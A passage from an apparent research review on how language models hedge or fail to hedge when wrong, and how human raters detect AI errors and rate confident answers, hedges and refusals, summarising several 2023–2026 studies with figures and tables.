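This would matter less if models hedged mainly when they were wrong, because even a vague sense of doubt would then be useful. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge when they are wrong. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each question in full and again with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not tell the models to express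 doubt, so any hedging was unprompted.

Models left 75.3% of wrong answers unhedged, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only weakly, with an AUC of 0.56.

In the same figures, about 44% of the answers the models attempted were wrong. Even a reader who noticed every hedge and rejected those answers would gain little, because 40% of the remaining answers would still be wrong, and the reader would have rejected one in nine of the right answers.

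When a question was missing a reference, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed who or what was meant. Their error rate on attempted answers rose from 39% on the full versions to 52% on these. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% for the full versions, a difference that could easily be chance.

Two features of the study probably make the models' hedging look somewhat worse than it is. The coding rules grouped words such as "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" errors contained a mild qualification. The researchers also instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The five models tested did not include any of the strongest models of 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

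Asking a model to hedge when unsure makes the confidence of its wording match its correctness somewhat better. Tao and colleagues scored how confident models' answers sounded, using a small program trained to imitate human ratings, and then compared the scores with whether the answers were correct. When the prompt asked for hedges, GPT-5 mini's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a question set called PopQA and from 0.54 to 0.60 on another, NQ-Open. Its AUC was higher on SimpleQA, at 0.76 with the ordinary prompt and 0.81 with the hedging prompt, but Tao and colleagues counted refusals as answers with zero confidence, and GPT-5 mini declines many SimpleQA questions. Its SimpleQA scores therefore partly reflect which questions it refuses, as well as how it words doubtful answers.

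Models' own confidence signals are imperfect, which also limits what better wording can achieve. Even at an AUC of 0.85, the top of the usual range in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about 0.95. The paper proposes hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them, with wording that reflects whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. This would preserve the useful guesses but would not warn readers about errors that the model repeats every time.

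Together with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, these figures suggest that much of the information is lost before a reader sees the answer. The internal signal of the models in their experiment scored about 0.75, while the ordinary hedges of other models, measured by Sadi and colleagues, scored 0.56. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it makes carelessness a much less likely explanation for the participants' scores of 0.59 to 0.60.

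### Hedges placed exactly on the errors

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what readers do when hedges are accurate. They used recordings of a puzzle game played by a person and an AI model, GPT-4.1. The person describes a piece, and the model picks one from 24 similar-looking pieces and reports what it has done. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces or the board. 210 participants in the United Kingdom took the person's point of view, read the exchange and said whether they would accept the move. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

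Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to about half of the model's errors and none of its correct moves. In another, they added the same kind of hedge whenever the model's stated uncertainty passed a threshold.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
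| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges placed on errors | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description alone helped considerably, because participants could compare it with the instruction. Accurate hedges helped further, reducing acceptance of the errors they marked from 59% to 34%. The small drop in acceptance of correct moves was not statistically significant. With these hedges, participants did about as well as those who could see the board.

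Even so, they accepted a third of the errors that came with an explicit warning. The study gave them no feedback, so they had no way of knowing that the warnings were perfectly placed.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much worse, marking 29 errors and 13 correct moves. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of the hedged correct moves fell from 87% to 49%, though the researchers report this figure only descriptively. Overall, participants who saw these hedges were no better at telling correct moves from errors than those who saw the description without hedges.

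The study tested the model's hedges on moves where they were nearly uninformative. Hedged moves were wrong 69% of the time, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so random hedges would have done almost as well. The model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.5 on this subset, compared with 0.65 on the full set of recorded moves. The experiment therefore shows how readers with no other source respond to nearly uninformative hedges. It doesn't show that a moderately good signal would do harm.

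The task also differs from rating factual answers. A description of a puzzle piece gives the reader something to check, whereas a sentence about an unfamiliar capital city usually doesn't. (Poelitz and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues as finding that hedges did not improve accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report that first-person hedges did.)

### What readers can be blamed for

In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers referred to "the inability of users to discern the reliability of LLM responses". This describes the result accurately but puts too much of the blame on users. According to the same statement, models don't automatically indicate how confident they are. Readers can't detect doubt that a model never expressed, and they responded in the right direction when the researchers put doubt into words. It is also understandable that they took plain statements as confident ones,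 since people ordinarily speak plainly when they are confident.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. A longer explanation could in principle justify more confidence by giving the reader more to check, but participants were apparently responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its quality.

Evidence is less settled on whether readers learn from a model's mistakes. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was right from its reported confidence alone. Some saw an overconfident system, some an underconfident one, and some one that was wrong more often when it reported higher confidence. Their predictions improved steadily in all three cases. People can evidently correct for misleading confidence reports, even reversed ones, if the task focuses their attention on them.

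*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants learned much less about a model's reliability when it tried to change their minds. A model that had been wrong on the last four trials persuaded them as often as one that had been right. Reliance fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were already very confident in their own answer and had feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. In one experiment, reliance was already 83% on the first trial. Even helpful human advisers persuaded participants less often than models whose advice was mixed.

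The two results may be compatible. Readers can judge a bare confidence score only by its track record, while an argument encourages them to judge each case afresh, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer can persuade them. Raters usually have an argument to judge. It is fair to expect them to remember that a model has misled them before, but only if someone tells them that it has.

Raters may also be part of the reason models seldom hedge. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in existing preference data chose hedged answers slightly less often than unhedged ones, so training a model on those choices favors unhedged answers.

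## Experiments on telling true answers from false ones

Raters' slight preference for unhedged answers would matter less if raters noticed when those answers were wrong. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice. Other researchers have since planted errors in answers, warned readers about them, recorded readers' brain activity and given people advice that was nearly always wrong. They estimate that people catch anywhere from under a tenth to about nine in ten errors, and much of that range comes from differences in how they designed the experiments.

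### Errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do everyday tasks. Using different versions of a hidden instruction, they told the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, or to use complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for seven kinds of error, including false statements. A second group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer sounded. Hosking and colleagues then labeled 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate how many really contained errors.

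| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers undercounted errors in every style, by a factor of eleven in assertive answers but less than two in cautious ones. They also ranked the styles in reverse order, reporting the most errors in cautious answers. By the researchers' count, those had the fewest, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught roughly 9% of the errors in assertive answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 57% in cautious ones.

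If raters gave zero to every answer they marked as false and full marks to the rest, assertive answers would still average about 98% of full marks, so hedging could raise a model's score very little.

The study may understate how well the crowdworkers can judge answers. They were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

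Hosking and colleagues also combined four crowdworkers' verdicts by majority vote, which discards an error that only one person spots. If four people each independently caught 20% of errors, the majority vote would catch only about 10%, counting a tie as half. If they each caught 55%, it would catch about 57%. The voting rule could therefore account for part of the gap between assertive and cautious answers, though it can't explain why the crowdworkers put the styles in the wrong order.

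Hosking and colleagues used their own labels as the gold labels. Once answers in which the model refused are excluded, their percentages fit 12 errors among 59 ordinary answers, 14 among 57 assertive ones and 6 among 48 cautious ones. With numbers this small, the difference between ordinary and assertive answers could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, and the tone of the answers may have influenced them.

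### How much truth counts in an overall score

A rater who notices an error may still give the answer a good score. Hosking and colleagues ran an earlier experiment on 900 texts, some written by four models and some by people. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and another gave overall quality scores. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which estimates how much each kind of error lowers the score and sets the weakest effects to zero. Six of the ten kinds had some effect. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while false statements and misreadings of the prompt had much smaller effects.

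The regression used errors that crowdworkers had marked, so raters may care about truth more than its results suggest. If the raters and the crowdworkers both missed most false statements, those statements would seem to have little effect on the scores, however much the raters valued accuracy. A developer who trains on the scores gets much the same result whether raters miss errors or don't care about them.

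Raters' judgments of truth were also related to their general impressions of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They may have decided an answer was bad and then assumed it contained errors.

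In the experiment with hidden instructions, the correlation between assertiveness and quality scores was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Assertive wording may raise scores, or better answers may sound more assured. The experiment only partly settles which explanation is right, because the hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious version of one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater could fairly give that reply a low score for not answering the question. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

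Llama 2, the only model in the experiment that its developer had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models make different errors and write differently.

In an experiment by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers, according to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The users may still have noticed every error, because eloquence could have raised the first system's ratings as much as its mistakes lowered them. A developer who saw only the ratings could not tell which system was accurate.

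Similarly, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

### Planted errors and a general warning

People notice some errors without help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer general-knowledge questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer, one with a subtle invention (minor) and one with an obvious invention (major). In one example, "white" became a "pale violet hue" in the minor version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the major one. Each of 419 participants in the United States read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

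Participants gave true answers an average rating of 3.99, answers with minor errors 3.21 and answers with major errors 2.43, so they clearly responded to the difference. Nahar and colleagues counted an error as detected only if the participant rated the answer 1 or 2. By that rule, participants detected 29% of minor errors and 53% of major ones, and correctly accepted 72% of true answers.

Nahar and colleagues say that participants who saw no warning detected false answers at a rate near or below chance. They put chance at 40% because someone picking points on the five-point scale at random would choose a 1 or a 2, the ratings that counted as detection, two times in five. That is a poor benchmark for people who mostly believe what they read, because they can reject fewer than 40% of false answers and still trust them less than true ones, as these participants did. The scoring also counts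 "unsure" as a miss, though it may have been the most honest response for someone who didn't know the subject.

Half of the participants saw a notice with every answer that responses might contain inaccurate information. Detection of minor errors was 32% with the notice and 25% without it, and detection of major errors was 57% compared with 48%. Ratings of true answers hardly differed (4.00 and 3.98). Since the notice was the same for every answer, it gave no clue about which ones were false, so the participants must already have had some relevant knowledge or suspicion that it prompted them to use. That suggests readers miss some errors because they aren't looking for them. Participants who saw the notice still missed most of the minor errors. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was also more apt than it would be in ordinary use.

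Participants could also press "like" or "dislike", as ChatGPT users can, before they rated accuracy. They liked 71% of true answers, 52% of answers with minor errors and 34% of answers with major errors. They disliked 28% of the answers with minor errors, so those answers received nearly twice as many likes as dislikes. The notice increased dislikes of false answers but had no significant effect on likes. Training a model on this feedback would discourage major errors more strongly than minor ones.

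When asked why they had judged answers to be false, 71% of participants mentioned claims that couldn't be verified, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. Readers can look for logical errors and a lack of common sense without knowing the facts, but they can't detect a coherent, plausible false statement this way.

### Brain responses to missed errors

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 27 people to look for signs that readers who miss an error sense something is wrong and then dismiss the feeling. Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds, read a model's description of it one word at a time, and said whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error that the model had made unprompted, such as a wrong object, count or position.

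Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. Their accuracy was higher for each type of error, between 86% and 91%. If those percentages cover only false sentences, as the labels suggest, participants must have rejected more than one in six of the true ones.

Words that participants recognized as wrong produced stronger responses than true words, starting about a tenth of a second after the word appeared and continuing through stages that researchers associate with understanding and reanalysis. When participants failed to recognize a word as wrong, their responses did not differ significantly from those to true words at any stage. A program trained on the recordings distinguished recognized errors from true words and sentences with AUC values from 0.80 to 0.98. For missed errors, the values were between 0.49 and 0.57, close to chance.

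Zhu and colleagues conclude that missed errors did not trigger the usual checking process. That is plausible, but participants missed only about seven false sentences each, so the averages for missed errors are noisy. The study could reliably detect only medium or large differences. It also left out true sentences that participants had wrongly rejected, so there is no way to tell whether the stronger response came from the error itself or from the participant's belief that there was one.

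Everyone in this task had just seen the picture that served as evidence, so people who missed a wrong count may have forgotten what it showed. But a rater who misses a wrong date in a biography may never have known the right one. The results are therefore only a limited guide to how well people judge factual answers, though they do not support the hope that a rater's vague unease could reveal errors in answers the rater judges correct.

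### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Raters usually read a model's answer before they have worked out their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how having an answer available affects people's sense of how much they know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

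In Study 1a, participants without advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed saved wrong answers instead. Participants without advice then declined 44% of the questions, and those with advice declined 3%.

The later studies tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, every question came with a reminder of these payments. In Study 4, the advice also appeared automatically.

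| Study and payment | Declined, no advice | Declined, with advice | Correct, no advice | Correct, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

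Across the unpaid groups in these three studies, the advice reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, or by about two-thirds. Some participants must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for a wrong suggestion.

Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without advice or payment, participants' average confidence was 30 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy on average. With advice, average confidence rose to 76 and accuracy fell to 10%.

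Payment helped somewhat. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and got more questions right when advice was available. In Study 3, payment reversed about a fifth of the drop in "I don't know" answers and just under a third of the drop in correct ones. Even so, at the stated rates, the average paid participant with access to advice would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without access and nothing for someone who declined every question.

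Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty to respond after seeing a fluent answer. A simpler possibility is that participants kept the same standard for answering but were wrong about the advice. The payments made answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and the paid participants in Study 2 who could ask for advice reported an average of 74, so answering made sense given their own estimates. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate trust in the AI from a lower threshold for answering.

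They also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know the researchers had chosen questions that the model would fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do when people expect it to be right, but they don't show that people trust AI too much on average. Nobody has repeated them with advice that is usually correct.

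### How the design changes the detection rate

These studies used very different materials, so their detection rates can't be averaged into a single figure for how well people spot errors.

| Study | Source of the errors | False items | What people could check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | models' own errors | about 20% of ordinary answers | Google or Wikipedia, in under three minutes per pair |
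| Nahar and colleagues | inventions written on request | 67% | mostly their own knowledge, at about 43 seconds per answer |
| Zhu and colleagues | a model's own errors, selected by hand | 50% | a picture they had just seen |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | a model's own errors on questions it usually fails | nearly 100% | their memory of the film; use of other sources not recorded |

Someone who believed everything would be right about 80% of the time on Hosking and colleagues' ordinary answers, 50% of the time on Zhu and colleagues' sentences, 33% of the time on Nahar and colleagues' answers and almost never on the film questions. An overall accuracy of 84% is therefore impressive on Zhu and colleagues' sentences but barely better than believing everything on Hosking and colleagues' ordinary answers.

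The share of false items also changes how people behave. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often targets appeared in a labeling task. As targets became more common, annotators missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one version of the task, individual annotators missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items contained one. Combining the labels of more annotators made the miss rate worse, because a majority vote strengthens an error that most people make. If readers of AI answers behave the same way, experiments in which half or more of the answers are false will overstate how often people catch false answers, and how often they reject true ones, when they use a model that is usually right.

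Researchers who plant errors know exactly what is false and can compare true and false answers to the same question. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of refusals, used planted errors for this reason, with equal numbers of true and false answers. But a model's own errors probably cluster on obscure topics, where readers also know little, and planted errors don't follow that pattern. If readers catch 80% of errors on familiar topics and 10% on obscure ones, they will catch 45% of errors planted evenly across both. If nine in ten of a model's own errors concern obscure topics, readers will catch only 17% of those errors.

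Planted errors may also be easier to spot because the model was trying to invent something, as with the neon green. Using a model's own errors may not avoid this problem. For example, Zhu and colleagues picked sentences that clearly contained an error, which removed the borderline cases.

Being able to look things up should help people detect false answers, but only if they do it and a good source exists. The time they have matters as much as whether they are allowed to search, since a professional fact-checker with an hour can check an answer more thoroughly than a crowdworker with three minutes, even if both may use Google. Researchers who want to measure unaided judgment can't see what participants do in another browser window. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* excluded one participant who admitted using outside sources, but others may have used them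 without saying so.

That study also shows how much the results can depend on the choice of questions. Its researchers wanted difficult questions and tested 30 in advance. Each had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. People scored 47% on average, with an average confidence of 64%, and accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. Most people already believed the wrong answer to the lowest-scoring questions, so they would probably do little to challenge a model that gave it. On the highest-scoring questions, most people could reject a wrong answer from memory. Zhu and colleagues chose a task that required almost no background knowledge, which helps to explain their high detection rate.

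Nahar and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they knew the answers, because the question might have made everyone more careful and hidden the effect of the warning. Their detection rates therefore count people who knew an answer was false together with people who merely found it odd.

Merely asking about errors has a similar effect. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the people who marked errors also gave overall quality scores, and these followed the errors more closely than the scores from people who had only judged quality. Every detection rate in these studies comes from people who were asked about accuracy. A rater asked only to choose the better of two answers probably notices fewer errors.

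## Experiments on how people rate an admission of uncertainty

Whether a model gains by guessing depends partly on how people rate an honest "I don't know" compared with a confident error. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports the most direct test, an experiment led by Mahjabin Nahar, who also led the study of planted errors in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. Psychologists have studied a similar question for decades with human advisers and witnesses, and their results help explain when people penalize doubt or accept it.

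### Refusals compared with false answers

In February 2026, Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on general topics such as health, law and finance. With each question, a participant saw either a true answer, a hallucination or a refusal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the true answer and the hallucination for each question, and every refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same words.

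There were five groups, each shown 18 responses. One group saw nine true answers, nine hallucinations and no refusals. Two groups saw eight true answers, eight hallucinations and two refusals, and the other two saw seven true answers, seven hallucinations and four refusals. In one group of each pair, the refusals included a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of everything except the refusals.

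In all four groups that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred hallucinations to refusals even though they rated hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than true answers.

| Average satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 responses | 1.23 | 1.91 |
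| Four refusals in 18 responses | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. The smaller increase in the groups with four refusals was not statistically significant.

The group that saw no refusals gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.38. True answers rated about 0.75 higher than hallucinations, which implies averages of roughly 3.8 and 3.0. A model trained to maximize these ratings would therefore score higher by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong than by refusing, even if it gave a reason for the refusal.

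Nobody told participants which answers were false, and they might have rated hallucinations much lower if they had known. But even then, guesses might have scored better on average than refusals. Suppose raters learned of every error and gave it the minimum score of 1, while still giving correct answers 3.8. A guess would then score higher on average than a refusal with a reason if it had more than about a one-in-three chance of being right, and higher than a bare refusal if it had a one-in-twelve chance.

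The design may have made refusals look worse than they would in ordinary use. "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" is a harsh question to ask about a response that contains no answer. "I'm unable to answer" may also have sounded like a company rule rather than an admission of ignorance, which could be one reason why the explanations helped. The researchers assigned refusals to questions without regard to what the models knew and left out obscure topics, so participants may often have felt that a competent system would have answered. Participants also had no use for the answers, so a false one did them no harm.

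The experiment tested only flat refusals, not hedged answers such as "I think it's X, but I'm not sure", so it doesn't show how people would score a well-calibrated hedge compared with a confident error.

### Whether admitting doubt makes other answers more credible

Nahar, Lee and colleagues found no sign that a system gets more credit for its answers when it declines some questions. Accuracy ratings for true answers were about the same across all five groups, and so were the ratings for hallucinations. People who had seen the system refuse didn't find its answers more confident either. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically recognize caution as discernment.

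In this experiment, though, half of the answers were false in every group, so the system that sometimes refused was no more reliable when it answered than the system that never refused, and participants who gave it no extra credit were right. A model that declined mainly the questions it would get wrong would make fewer errors in its remaining answers, and its users might come to trust those answers more.

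An assistant that hedges some of its messages may sound less sure in the others too. In the puzzle experiment of Poelitz and colleagues, hedges placed exactly on errors lowered the assistant's apparent confidence in those moves by 50 points out of 100, but lowered participants' estimates of how likely the moves were to be correct by only 17. The assistant also seemed less confident in its other errors, which had no hedge, at 70 instead of 85.

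People are more forgiving when they rate a system overall than when they rate single responses. At the end of the refusal experiment, participants rated the system on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness and whether they would use it again. These ratings didn't differ significantly among the five groups. People can evidently dislike each refusal without thinking less of the system, but RLHF usually uses ratings of single responses, where the penalty was large.

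The exception was people who strongly dislike ambiguity, a trait psychologists call need for cognitive closure. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also slightly worse at distinguishing true answers from hallucinations, with an accuracy gap of 0.72 points compared with 0.93 for people low in the trait. A developer who reduced refusals to please these users would give more guesses to people who are somewhat less able to spot wrong ones.

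### Reactions from people who need the answers

People who need an answer for work have more to lose from a false one. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, an AI assistant that answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports. If the library doesn't support an answer, AVA replies "I don't know", gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask. The researchers interviewed 20 users, including university lecturers, independent researchers and staff of nonprofit organizations.

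Most of these users welcomed the "I don't know" replies. One said of AVA, "If it doesn't know, it will not provide you data." Another called "I don't know" "half of the answer", and some took it as a sign of a gap in the research. Others rephrased the question. Two users saw the replies as a limitation of the system, and one said that after enough of them "I'm just going to go and use Google." A user who otherwise praised AVA thought the phrase sounded "so rude" and would have preferred a question such as "do you mean?"

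These interviews show the range of opinion well, but they are a poor guide to how common each opinion is. The interviewees had answered a survey and volunteered to say more, whereas 73% of AVA's users never came back after one session. People who had given up on AVA and gone to Google were less likely to be among the 20. Several of the researchers also worked for the World Bank, which may have encouraged polite answers.

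Tolerance probably also depends on how often a system declines to answer. AVA declined between 40% and 70% of questions early on, when its library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000 in July 2025. Its users also had page-level citations and a source many already trusted. Participants in the refusal experiment had neither, so the warmer reception of AVA's "I don't know" can't be attributed to higher stakes alone.

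### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

In a classic study of human advisers, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that adviser knew more, and in the third experiment the adviser's confidence affected how many correct calls they believed the adviser had made. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

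The preference can conflict with a proper scoring rule. Suppose two advisers each predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven of them do. The adviser who gave each stock a 70% chance of rising has a Brier score of 0.21, and the one who gave each a 95% chance has a worse score of about 0.27. People who use the confidence heuristic would pick the second adviser.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished an adviser who seems unsure from advice that describes an uncertain event. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice, made forecasts, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples from baseball and basketball. Participants thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think" than of those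 who just predicted that the Chicago Cubs would win. But they did not object to an adviser who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them "more likely" to win, or predicted a range for the total score. When choosing between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

Participants still disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". According to INSEAD Knowledge, they also preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones near 50%. People therefore accept probabilities as advice but prefer high ones, which helps to reconcile these results with those of Price and Stone, whose advisers both gave probabilities.

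The same distinction may apply to AI answers. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in a search engine more clearly than impersonal ones did. Zhou and colleagues found a slight bias against hedged answers in preference data, which may partly be a bias against sounding unsure.

Rating an adviser highly is different from following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether people follow it in 12 further studies. The 17,615 participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. Most of them predicted the results of sports games, then saw a forecast that usually came from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points, while others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an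 interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The result didn't depend on the quality of the advice or on whether people could see the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval lets people check whether their own guess is reasonable, and that they may feel obliged to change a guess that falls outside it.

People may not welcome the same honesty about facts. Nobody can know the score of tomorrow's game, so a range is a sensible reply, but someone who gives a range for the year a treaty was signed has failed to find out. Rude (2023) predicted in a talk on expert forecasts that people would find ranges more credible for random events and precise answers more credible for things an expert could know. The advisers in Gaertig and Simmons's studies also always gave a usable forecast, which "I don't know" does not provide, so the results are better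 evidence for giving an answer with a probability attached than for refusing to answer.

People can also learn more from an adviser's confidence when it varies. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert by varying their confidence, even if this lowers their average confidence. It also finds that people inclined to reflective thinking consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. A model that hedged only its doubtful answers could therefore seem more expert over a long conversation, but a rater who sees one answer before moving on to another model's cannot notice the variation.

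### What happens when people learn of an error

Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility once people know that the speaker was wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on witness testimony. In one, as the British Psychological Society describes it, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

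Both witnesses had made an error, so the difference in their confidence probably caused the reversal. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that a witness's credibility depended on whether their confidence matched their accuracy. They argue that people rely on confidence until they get evidence of how well it matches accuracy. If so, raters who prefer a confident answer may simply lack that evidence.

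Feedback seems to have a weaker effect on ratings of a persuasive AI model. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to follow its advice in a real situation.

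| Model's record on the first four questions | How often it seemed wrong (1 to 7) | Willingness to follow its advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 2.5 |

Students noticed that the model in the middle row made more mistakes, but they were almost as willing to follow its advice as that of a model with a perfect record. Even the model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question, though the researchers had chosen a question each student was unsure about.

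The results may differ from those of the witness experiments because Tenney and colleagues' participants could compare a confident witness with a cautious one who had made the same mistake. The students dealt with only one model, which always argued as persuasively as it could, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred a model that admitted doubt.

### Calibrated and overconfident systems

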